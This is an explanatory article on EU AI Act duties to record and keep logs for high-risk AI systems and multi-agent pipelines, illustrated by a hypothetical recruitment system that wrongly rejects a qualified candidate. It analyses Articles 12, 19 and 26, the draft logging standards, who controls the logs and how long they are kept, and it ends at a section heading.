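# Logging and traceability duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems and multi-step agents

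## Who the logging rules cover and when they apply

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and places few duties on most AI systems. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and border control. These systems must be able to record events automatically while they run, and the organisations that build and use them must keep the resulting logs, generally for at least six months.

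The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system treated someone unfairly, for instance in hiring. Logging rules are meant to help with this problem. A log alone does not solve it, but without one an investigator has little to start from.

As of December 2026, the record-keeping duties are law but do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

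### Providers and deployers

The Act divides its duties mainly between two roles. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A software company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool to sort applications is a deployer. A company that builds a system for its own use is both.

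The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also covers companies based outside the EU if someone uses their systems' output in the EU.

The split between provider and deployer matters for logs because the provider decides what the system can record, while the deployer runs the system and may or may not have the resulting files. It also affects which authority can request them. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots). This covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An employer that only buys such a system still answers to its national authority.

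### Four agents and a rejected candidate

Suppose an employer in the EU buys a recruitment system from a software company. The system consists of four AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human involvement in between. Here the work goes as follows:

1. A reading agent takes in each application and extracts the candidate's qualifications and work history.
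2. A scoring agent rates the candidate against the requirements of the job.
3. A checking agent compares the score with the application and confirms or corrects it.
4. A drafting agent writes the reply.

A multi-agent pipeline is a group of agents that pass work to one another in this way, each with its own role. One candidate has every qualification the job requires, but the pipeline gives her a low score and the employer rejects her.

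A tool call is an agent's use of a piece of software, for example to open an attachment or look up a university in a database. The context is everything the underlying language model receives before it produces its next output: its instructions, the documents and the results of earlier tool calls. A certificate that never enters the scoring agent's context cannot raise the score, however good the scoring is. A handoff is the point where one agent passes its work to another.

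Each of these actions can leave its own entry, called a step record. A trace is all the step records of one run, linked so that someone can reconstruct their order and how they depend on each other. A plain log may only list events and their times, which could be enough for a system that does one thing. With four agents and hundreds of applications in progress at once, the links let an investigator work back from the rejection letter to the document behind it.

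The same letter to the candidate could result from an error by any of the three agents. The reading agent may have dropped a certificate, the scoring agent may have had the certificate but given it no weight, or the checking agent may have changed a good score to a bad one.

### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6 of the Act has two routes into the high-risk class. The product route covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices and toys are typical examples. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route slightly, so an AI feature that only adds convenience or efficiency now counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety.

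The other route depends on how a system is used. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk by this route, a system must serve one of the listed uses, not just operate in one of the areas. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can amend it. Recruiting and selecting people are listed uses, so the four-agent system falls under this route.

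The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May 2026, interpret Article 6. Much of the interpretation depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so a high-risk hiring system stays high-risk even if a recruiter signs off every rejection. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and in the Commission's view a provider cannot also rely on that oversight to avoid the classification.

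Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, such as those that score job applicants on their suitability. Profiling means evaluating personal characteristics by automated processing of personal data.

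### How the Act treats agents

The Act has no legal category for AI agents, but the European Commission considers them covered by the Act's existing rules. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the Commission's help site for the Act, describes an agent as something that takes in input from its environment and acts on it in ways that may affect that environment. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which is enough to make it an AI system under the Act's definition. The rules for AI systems then apply, including the high-risk rules if the agent's purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. The Commission says its thinking about agents is still preliminary.

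The 2026 amendment added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act in a new Annex XIV, in a list of codes that describe which technologies a conformity assessment body is competent to examine. The code creates no duties for anyone who uses an agent.

So an agent counts as an AI system, but it is harder to say whether four agents are four systems or one. If they were four, a provider could argue that only the two middle agents are high-risk, because the reading agent just prepares documents and the drafting agent just writes letters. The logging duties would then not cover the reading agent, where a certificate might have gone missing.

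Under the draft guidelines, most of this argument would fail. The European Commission would assess several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Parts that might qualify for the exemption on their own would lose it if the overall system influences key aspects of the decision. The draft expressly includes agents that interact through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The stated aim is to stop providers from designing systems to avoid the rules.

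A part can still fall outside the logging rules if it is separable and does not feed or structure output that materially influences the individual case. The reading agent clearly fails this test, because the score depends on what it extracts. The drafting agent might pass, because it works after the score is final and an employer could replace it with a standard letter without changing who gets an interview. But if the provider sells the four agents as one recruitment system, calling the drafting agent separable seems hard to justify. Keeping fewer records of its work would also be unwise, because the letter may contain the only reasons the candidate ever sees.

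The draft also covers tools not built specifically for hiring. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the intended purpose as including those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the product's marketing shows it ranking CVs. This approach could cover many general office agents, because they are marketed as able to do nearly any task.

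The guidelines are not binding even in final form, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also late. Arendt's *AI Act*, a law firm's timeline, gives the Commission's deadline for issuing them as 2 February 2026 and the end of the consultation on the draft as 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission has promised the final text by the end of 2026. As of early December it had not appeared.

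The single-system reading seems likely to survive, because classification depends on purpose and splitting the software into four pieces does not change its purpose. The passage on broadly applicable systems is more open to challenge. The Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, and the draft extends this to uses the provider failed to rule out. A court may or may not accept that extension as a guard against evasion.

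### When a deployer becomes a provider

An employer that buys a hiring system and follows the instructions remains a deployer. Article 25(1) of the Act turns it into a provider, with a provider's much longer list of duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
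- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is the easiest of these for employers to trigger by accident when they experiment with agents. For example, a personnel department might connect a general office assistant to the applications inbox and tell it to rank the candidates, even though the assistant's provider has clearly and consistently excluded hiring from its uses. The employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system without anyone having written code, and must make sure that the system can log what the Act requires.

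It is harder to tell what counts as a substantial modification in a pipeline. Replacing the scoring agent's model or adding a fifth agent might qualify. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the 2026 amendment calls for guidelines on both Article 25 and Article 26, which covers deployers' duties.

Under the amendment, the original provider is also no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new one, including by supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer with the repurposed office assistant may therefore have all the duties of a provider but no right under this paragraph to the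 information it needs to meet them.

Article 25(4) may help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the models, tools and other parts inside it to set out the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model. The text does not make clear whether an employer can use Article 25(4) to get what is withheld under the exception in Article 25(2). It would be useful for the coming guidelines to clarify this.

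### When the duties start

The legislators postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

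These are the dates under the amended Act:

| Kind of system | High-risk rules apply from | Before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as toys or medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | only after a significant change in design | same rule, with 2 August 2026 as the cut-off |
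| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems can also cover copies sold later. Under a recital that the European Union added in 2026, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the market. If the software company first sells its hiring system in March 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, the Act's logging duties would not apply to a copy that an employer buys in 2029. Any significant change in design after 2 December 2027 ends the exemption. A pipeline of agents would probably not stay exempt for long, because vendors often replace the models inside their products, but the Act does not specify whether a new model alone is a significant change.

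The 2 August 2030 deadline for public authorities seems to apply only to existing high-risk systems, because the sentence that sets it is in the paragraph on those systems. Cooley lists it as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general. On the narrower reading, a city that puts a new benefits-assessment system into service in 2028 has to keep its logs from the start.

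The amendment did not change the wording of Article 12 (what a system must be able to record), Article 19 (the logs that providers keep) or Article 26 (the duties of deployers, including the six-month minimum). However, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law already gives equivalent or better protection. That range includes Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts, which could change what an AI-based medical device must record without changing the duty of a hospital that uses it to keep the logs.

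The amendment goes further for machinery, moving AI in machines out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime and into the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add matching requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. A factory may therefore run a machine that records its own operation without having a duty under the AI Act's product route to keep the record.

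## What a high-risk system must record automatically

Article 12(1) of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 12(2) lists the purposes the records must serve. Article 12(3) lists specific data to record, but only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. The provider of any other high-risk system, such as the four-agent recruitment system, has to work out which events to record. Two technical standards should eventually make this easier, but neither has any legal effect under the Act yet.

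### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

Article 12(1) requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, so a log that recruiters type up themselves is not enough. AGLedger's founder, Michael Cooper, says that a record someone rebuilds after the fact would not comply either, according to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*. This seems right, since the system did not automatically record the events that someone has to rebuild.

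The paragraph covers how the provider designs the system. If an employer turns off logging, the system may still meet Article 12, but the employer would probably break its separate duty to follow the instructions for use.

Under Article 12(2), the logging must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. It must capture events relevant to:

1. identifying situations that may result in the system presenting a risk or in a substantial modification;
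2. the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring;
3. the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

"Presenting a risk" is a term from EU product safety law. A system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. In hiring, the most obvious concern is discrimination. A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the scoring model changes, the log should show that it changed and when, so that someone can judge whether the change is a substantial modification, but it does not have to include that judgment.

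The second purpose refers to Article 72, which requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform, to check whether the systems still comply. Some of this data has to come from deployers. The third purpose refers to Article 26(5), which requires deployers to monitor how the system operates. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

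These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. Logs that serve them may help with an explanation, but a provider can meet Article 12 without designing its logs to explain decisions.

### The fixed list for biometric identification

Article 12(3) sets a minimum for remote biometric identification. The system must be able to record:

- the start and end of each period of use, with date and time;
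- the reference database against which the system checked the input data;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item identifies the people who confirmed a match, which supports another rule in the Act. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

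This short list lets an investigator reconstruct a disputed identification by showing when the system ran, what it compared with what, and who accepted the match. It is less useful for a missed identification, because the minimum does not include input data that produced no match. That limit is probably sensible, since recording everything would mean storing the faces of everyone who walked past the camera.

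Even these fields need interpretation. If a camera scans a railway station all day, "each use" could mean the whole day or each face it scans. The European draft standard on logging defines operational use as the continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, which would make the day a single use.

The Act has no equivalent of the biometric list for hiring, credit scoring or any other high-risk use. A list for hiring could have included the job requirements the system applied, the documents it read, the score and the recruiter who approved the outcome. Providers can use the biometric list as a model, but the Act does not require them to.

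### Instructions for reading the logs

Logs are of little use to an employer that cannot find or understand them. Article 13(3)(f) therefore requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms in the system that allow deployers to properly collect, store and interpret the logs.

For the recruitment system, the part on collecting should tell the employer where the logs are and how to export them. To store them, the employer needs to know the file format and roughly how much space the files take up. Interpreting them is probably the hardest part. Suppose an entry consists of a time, the label "agent 3" and the code "ADJ -22". The personnel department needs a key to understand that the checking agent lowered a candidate's score by 22 points.

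Customers have to monitor the system even when the provider holds all the logs on its own servers, and Article 12 lists that monitoring as one of the purposes of the logs. A provider might still rely on the words "where relevant" to argue that its customers have nothing to collect, but the argument looks weak.

### The European draft, prEN 18229-1

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the Act at the Commission's request. The one on logging is CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, which went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

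The May draft covers only logging. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version, a working document from January 2026, that also dealt with transparency and human oversight.

It defines an event broadly, as a change of state of any type or a change in a particular set of circumstances. An expected change that does not occur also counts. The examples include changes in inputs, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. Several involve sensors and devices, such as a temperature reading or a switch going from off to on. None involves a tool call or a handoff between agents.

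For Article 12, CEN's draft defines traceability more narrowly, as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A recruitment system could meet this standard while rating a well-qualified candidate badly, because it would still be the marketed version operating within its intended purpose. The definition also leaves out the deployer, although the draft elsewhere lists deployers' monitoring as one of the purposes of logging.

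The provider chooses the level of traceability based on hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to a possible source of harm. One criterion is whether the harm is irreversible, which affects how long the logs must be kept. Harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights, even if the person never becomes aware of it. This matters in hiring, because rejected candidates rarely learn how a system scored them.

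The clause on events to log follows the purposes in Article 12. It has separate headings for events that help analyse hazardous situations, indicate possible substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring, or help the deployer monitor the system's operation. Other clauses cover reassessing the choice of events over time and what the instructions for use should contain.

### The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970

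The second document is a draft standard on AI system logging from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, which put it to a vote in November 2025. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* is the European edition of that draft. It describes common logging capabilities and requirements for any AI system, for use with a risk management system.

The draft requires the organisation to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones to log. It does not set a fixed list of events. For example, a provider might have its recruitment system detect every spelling mistake in an application but treat none of them as relevant. It might treat an unreadable attachment as relevant and log it every time, because an applicant can be rejected over a missing qualification. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria.

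According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and logging also costs money and can slow a system down.

The draft groups the triggers, meaning the occurrences that cause the system to write an entry, under three headings:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests, the outcomes of those requests and information sent to users.
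- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks (inputs designed to mislead the system), unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain and model drift, which is a gradual change in how well a model performs.
- **Human oversight:** manual interventions and audits.

An entry can contain a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The entry for an unreadable certificate could give the time, name the reading agent, classify the event as a failed read, identify the file and mark the event as serious. An annex contains a fuller information model, a template for how the entries and their fields fit together, but only as an example. Two providers could therefore follow the standard and produce logs in quite different formats.

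*EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German technology association VDE, summarises the information that the draft requires. Much of it concerns errors: their codes, messages and severity, the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and the recovery steps. This information is useful when software breaks, but less so when working software produces a poor result, such as a low score for a qualified candidate, because that does not generate an error code.

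For deployers, the operational triggers matter most. To monitor a recruitment system, an employer needs two basic facts, the user's request and its outcome. Records of manual interventions also show how often its recruiters disagree with the software. The draft also separates access for AI users (roughly, deployers) from access for AI providers, because the two may need to see different things.

### How the two standards fit together

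*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one places it within the Act. This follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, names ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of that document's content part of the European standard's requirements. It also names the European standards on quality management and risk management as normative references, so a provider that wants to follow the draft will need all four documents. An annex to the draft sets out how its clauses relate to the requirements of the Act.

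This annex matters because of the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes in its request for the standards. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference has appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, after the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law.

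Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance with Article 12 in another way has to make the whole case itself. An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity by showing that a system falls short despite following the standard. The presumption does not help an employer that has failed in its duties as a deployer, because those are in Article 26.

The presumption may also be weaker for logging than for more mechanical requirements. These drafts require the provider to choose which events to log by assessing risk, so conformity depends on the quality of that assessment and is harder to check than it would be against a fixed list of fields. If a provider left dropped attachments out of the log because it judged the risk negligible, an authority could accept the standard and still dispute that the provider had followed it.

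### Where the standards stand

Neither logging standard gives a presumption of conformity as of early December 2026.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | at enquiry since 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | final international draft by June 2026, with publication of the European edition planned for 14 June 2027 |

*Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, titles the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European edition as a final draft.

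The planned dates are later than the standards bodies had hoped. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and had decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of how long citation in the Official Journal takes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standard gained legal effect about eleven weeks later, on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. If prEN 18229-1 comes out on 30 May 2027 and citation takes equally long, it would be cited in mid-August, less than four months before the rules for hiring systems start to apply. Software companies will have to design their logging well before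 then, so the first systems will probably follow drafts.

The European Ombudsman announced in November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wanted more openness in how the standards bodies reach their decisions (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the recruitment system should record

The Act does not list events for a recruitment system, but its purposes and the draft triggers suggest a reasonable selection:

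| Purpose | Events to record |
|---|---|
| Spotting risks | an attachment that the reading agent could not open or did not pass on; an application with hidden text that tries to steer the agents; a growing gap between the scores of men and women; an application in a language the provider never tested |
| Spotting substantial modifications | a new model behind any agent; new scoring instructions; an added agent or tool; use for a decision outside the intended purpose |
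| The provider's monitoring after sale | the version of each agent in use; the spread of scores over time; how often the checking agent changes a score; how often recruiters overrule the result |
| The deployer's monitoring in use | each application and its outcome; each warning; each approval or correction by a recruiter; any period when part of the system was not working |

Some of these are single occurrences, and others appear only across many entries. To detect that women's scores are falling, for instance, the system has to compare results across candidates, and it can do that only if the employer lawfully holds the necessary data about them.

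The rejected candidate's case shows how much depends on which events are selected for logging. Suppose first that the reading agent dropped her certificate. This is an event under the European draft because the certificate was expected to enter her profile and did not. But software can record such an omission only if someone has specified what should happen. The provider could have the system compare the attachments that arrived with those that reached the scoring agent, and log any difference.

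Now suppose the scoring agent received the certificate but gave it no weight. A log that records only problems would contain nothing about her, because no software failed, nobody attacked the system and the application was not unusual. A log of requests and outcomes would contain her application and low score, but it would not distinguish this case from the first unless it also showed what the scoring agent had received.

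If the checking agent changed a good score to a bad one, the log needs both scores. If the system kept only the final result, the log would show an application, a low score and a rejection, just as it would for the other two errors.

### Whether every agent step is an event

The Act does not define "event" or say whether each intermediate step of an agent counts as one. Counting every step would make the log much larger. If the recruitment system makes 40 model and tool calls for each application, 500 applications produce 20,000 step records.

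On its own, the European draft's definition would cover all of them, because every call changes the system's state. The CEN edition of the international draft also comes close to describing agents, since its possible sources of log data include handoffs of decisions between interacting AI systems, communication between a system and its components, and the use of stored or external data.

However, a log *can* include these sources, while the firm requirement is to select relevant events according to risk. The system must also make it possible to trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. Article 12(2) also refers to relevant events and an appropriate level of traceability, which suggests that the duty is not to record everything.

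A general duty to log every step therefore seems unlikely. But for this recruitment system, leaving out the handoffs and the reading of documents would be hard to justify, because without those records nobody could tell whether a low score came from a lost certificate or from harsh scoring. The case for recording each internal model call is weaker, especially if the log already shows each agent's inputs and outputs.

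Nannini and colleagues advise providers of agents to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider could start from this inventory and decide, with reasons, which items to log. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. An agent that builds up a memory of past candidates might drift in this way, which would be a reason to log each change to that memory.

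The Act is also unclear about how much of an event's content the log must hold. Article 12(3) requires biometric identification systems to log the input data that led to a match. For other systems, the Act does not specify whether an entry can note only that the scoring agent received a document or must include the document or a way of finding it. If the employer has since deleted the candidate's application, a bare note would show that the agent received a certificate, but not whether it was the right one.

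## Which logs the deployer must keep, and the six-month minimum

Article 26(6) of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to keep the logs "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system", as far as those logs are under their control. Deployers must keep them for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law.

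Providers have an almost identical duty under Article 19. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, it also covers only logs under their control, with the same six-month minimum and exception for other laws. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen therefore describes retention as a shared duty, with each side keeping the logs it controls. In practice, there may be two copies, one copy or no copy of the log about a candidate.

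### The system's logs and the deployer's own tracing

The duty covers only logs generated "by that high-risk AI system", which excludes much of what an employer has on file about a candidate. A recruiter's notes are not logs, because a person wrote them. The record that the employer's mail server makes of an arriving application is also excluded, because the server is not part of the recruitment system. But if the system copies the text of an application into its log, the employer has to keep that copy with the rest of the log.

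It is less clear whether Article 26(6) covers tracing that the deployer adds. Suppose the vendor's log shows only applications and outcomes, so the employer's IT department installs its own software to write a step record for every call the four agents make. Read literally, Article 26(6) does not cover these step records, because they were generated by the employer's software, not by the recruitment system. On that reading, the employer could delete them after a week.

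The answer may change if the provider designed the system to send its events to tracing software that the employer chooses. The system then generates the events and the employer's software only stores them, so they appear to be the system's own log. An employer that built the recruitment system itself is also its provider, and its tracing software is probably part of the system it put into service.

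Read literally, Article 26(6) does not require an employer that adds tracing because the vendor's log is poor to keep those traces, even though they are the best evidence of what happened. An authority might argue for a wider reading, since the point of logging is traceability, but the wording makes that difficult. The Commission could settle this in its planned guidelines on deployers' duties, which, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, will come after those on classification. Until then, it seems sensible to keep added traces for as long as the vendor's log, if data protection law allows it.

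### Who controls the logs

The Act does not define control, which could mean possessing the log files or having the power to decide what happens to them. The power to decide seems the better test, since an employer that rents cloud storage can keep or delete its files as freely as one that has its own server. Control can also be partial, because the duty applies "to the extent" that the deployer controls the logs.

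In the easiest case, the employer runs the software itself. The four agents write their logs on the employer's servers, and the employer must keep those logs. The provider has no duty to keep them unless the system also sends it copies.

Many employers will instead subscribe to a service whose vendor runs the agents and holds the logs. If the vendor is the provider, Article 19 requires it to keep them. The employer may still control part of the log, for instance if it can download the entries or choose how long the vendor stores them. An employer that sets retention to 30 days has probably broken Article 26(6), even though the files were never on its own machines.

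An employer that could have downloaded the logs but never did might argue that it never controlled them. That argument looks weak if the provider's instructions explain how to collect and store logs, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions and refers to paragraph 6. The argument is much stronger if the provider offers only a dashboard of scores. But the employer still has to monitor the system under Article 26(5), and it would struggle to do that without logs.

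The hardest case is when an agent calls an outside company's tool. Suppose the reading agent sends each degree certificate to a verification service, which replies that it cannot find the degree. If the recruitment system logs the request and the reply, whoever controls that log must keep them. The verification company may also have its own record of which database it searched and how it spelled the candidate's name. The recruitment system did not generate that record, and the company is neither the system's provider nor its deployer. The company could therefore delete its record the next day, and the reason for the failed search would be lost without anyone breaching Article 19 or Article 26(6).

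Resellers can create a similar gap. Article 24, on distributors, contains no duty to keep logs. If a reseller holds the logs and neither the employer nor the provider controls those logs, nobody has to keep them. A reseller that puts its own name on the system becomes the provider and must then keep the logs it holds.

The problem gets worse when a coordinating agent picks specialist agents from other companies while it is running, as in the systems Srinivasan describes on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website. The deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Srinivasan says exchanges between agents typically go unlogged, though she gives no figures. She wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, the instructions it received, its output and its developer.

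In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Nugteren writes that when a run crosses company boundaries, no single organisation sees all of it, and each provider can report only what its own logs contain. She recommends structured logs of agents' interactions, with more detail and longer retention where the risk is higher.

### What contracts can do

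Article 25(4) may help with outside tools, because it requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers of tools and models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the amendment made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. But the agreement exists to help the provider comply, and the employer is not a party to it.

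An employer therefore has to secure the rest in its own contract with the vendor. It could ask for:

- the right to export the complete log in a readable format, even after the subscription ends;
- a fixed retention period with a stated starting point;
- a stop on deletion whenever the employer reports a complaint or an incident;
- a list of the outside tools and agents that the system may call, with matching retention terms for their records;
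- shared reference numbers, so that an investigator can match a tool company's record to the right step in the run.

A right to export logs may give the employer control over them, and with it the duty to keep them. That duty is probably worth accepting, because otherwise the employer would depend on the vendor for evidence about its own decisions. A contract cannot release either side from its duties under the Act.

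Buyers can use the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* as a template. They include a full version for high-risk systems and a commentary. The clauses are for public buyers, but Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends them to private organisations as well. The high-risk version defines the public organisation's data sets to include those created or collected under the agreement (European Commission, 2025). A buyer could write a similar definition for logs.

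Templates solve only part of the problem. According to Nugteren, the Act gives deployers no framework for specifying what they require of a multi-agent system, including its logging, before they buy it. Deployers also have no standard way to check afterwards whether the system meets those requirements.

### How long is long enough

Six months is the minimum, and a longer period may be "appropriate to the intended purpose". Students who dispute an AI system's report of cheating will probably do so soon after an exam. A credit score can affect someone for years, so there is a stronger case for keeping its log longer. The provider defines the intended purpose and is well placed to recommend a period, but Article 13 does not require the instructions for use to include one. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can lengthen or shorten the period.

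It is easy to confuse the six months with the ten years in Article 18. For ten years after a system goes on the market or into service, its provider must keep:

- the technical documentation;
- the documentation of its quality management system;
- the EU declaration of conformity;
- any decisions and approved changes from the bodies that assessed the system.

These documents describe how the provider designed and checked the system, not what the system did with a particular application. An employer that is only a deployer does not have to keep them, and the ten-year rule does not apply to logs.

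Article 18 specifies when its ten-year period starts, but Articles 19 and 26(6) do not specify when the six-month minimum starts. Recital 81, which Mishcon de Reya lists alongside Article 19, is about quality management and does not specify this either.

### A rejection in January and a complaint in September

Suppose the software company first sells its recruitment system on 10 December 2027, just after the rules for hiring systems start to apply. A private employer begins using it immediately and can access and delete the logs. The reading agent opens the candidate's application on 10 January 2028, and the employer rejects her on 15 January. The employer fills the job and closes the hiring round on 20 March. On 4 September she complains to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

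Her complaint is not too late under Article 85, which sets no time limit. But the evidence that still exists depends on when the six months began:

| Six months counted from | When the employer may delete her log | Position on 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| the time the system wrote each entry | between 10 and 15 July 2028 | everything may be gone |
| the end of the hiring round | after 20 September 2028 | everything must still exist |
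| the day the employer stops using the system | six months after that day | everything must still exist |

The six-month minimum seems most naturally to run from the date of each entry, since the duty to keep an entry can hardly begin before the entry exists and the text mentions no later event. Counting from the end of use would force an employer to hold some entries for many years, which would be hard to reconcile with the data protection rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. A company policy could sensibly count from the end of the hiring round, but Article 26(6) does not mention that date.

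If six months was an appropriate period and no other law required more, then seven weeks before she complained the employer could lawfully have deleted every entry about her, including the list of attachments that the reading agent passed on, the score before and after the checking agent's review, the version of each agent and the recruiter's approval. The provider could have deleted its copy on the same day. The technical documentation would survive until December 2037, but it would not show which agent made the mistake. Running her application again would not establish this either, because the vendor may have replaced a model since January.

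So it matters whether six months is appropriate for a hiring system. The employer could argue that the system's purpose is to select someone for a job, and that this purpose ends when the job is filled. The employer could also keep anonymous statistics instead of individual records to monitor bias over time.

There are good arguments for a longer period, though. Rejected candidates often don't know that a system made an error and may find out only by comparing notes with others. An employer that recruits graduates once a year and keeps logs for six months would have no detailed records from the last round to compare with the new one. CEN's draft standard on logging also links the retention period to whether the harm is irreversible, and a rejected candidate usually can't get the lost job back. For an annual recruiter, a year seems easier to defend than six months. The Act leaves this judgment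 to the deployer, who would be wise to record the reasons for the chosen period.

If the complaint had come in June, the log would still have existed. Article 26(6) does not expressly pause the retention period when someone complains. But an employer that kept automatically deleting logs after an authority had asked about the case would find it hard to show that it was cooperating.

### Using the logs to monitor the system

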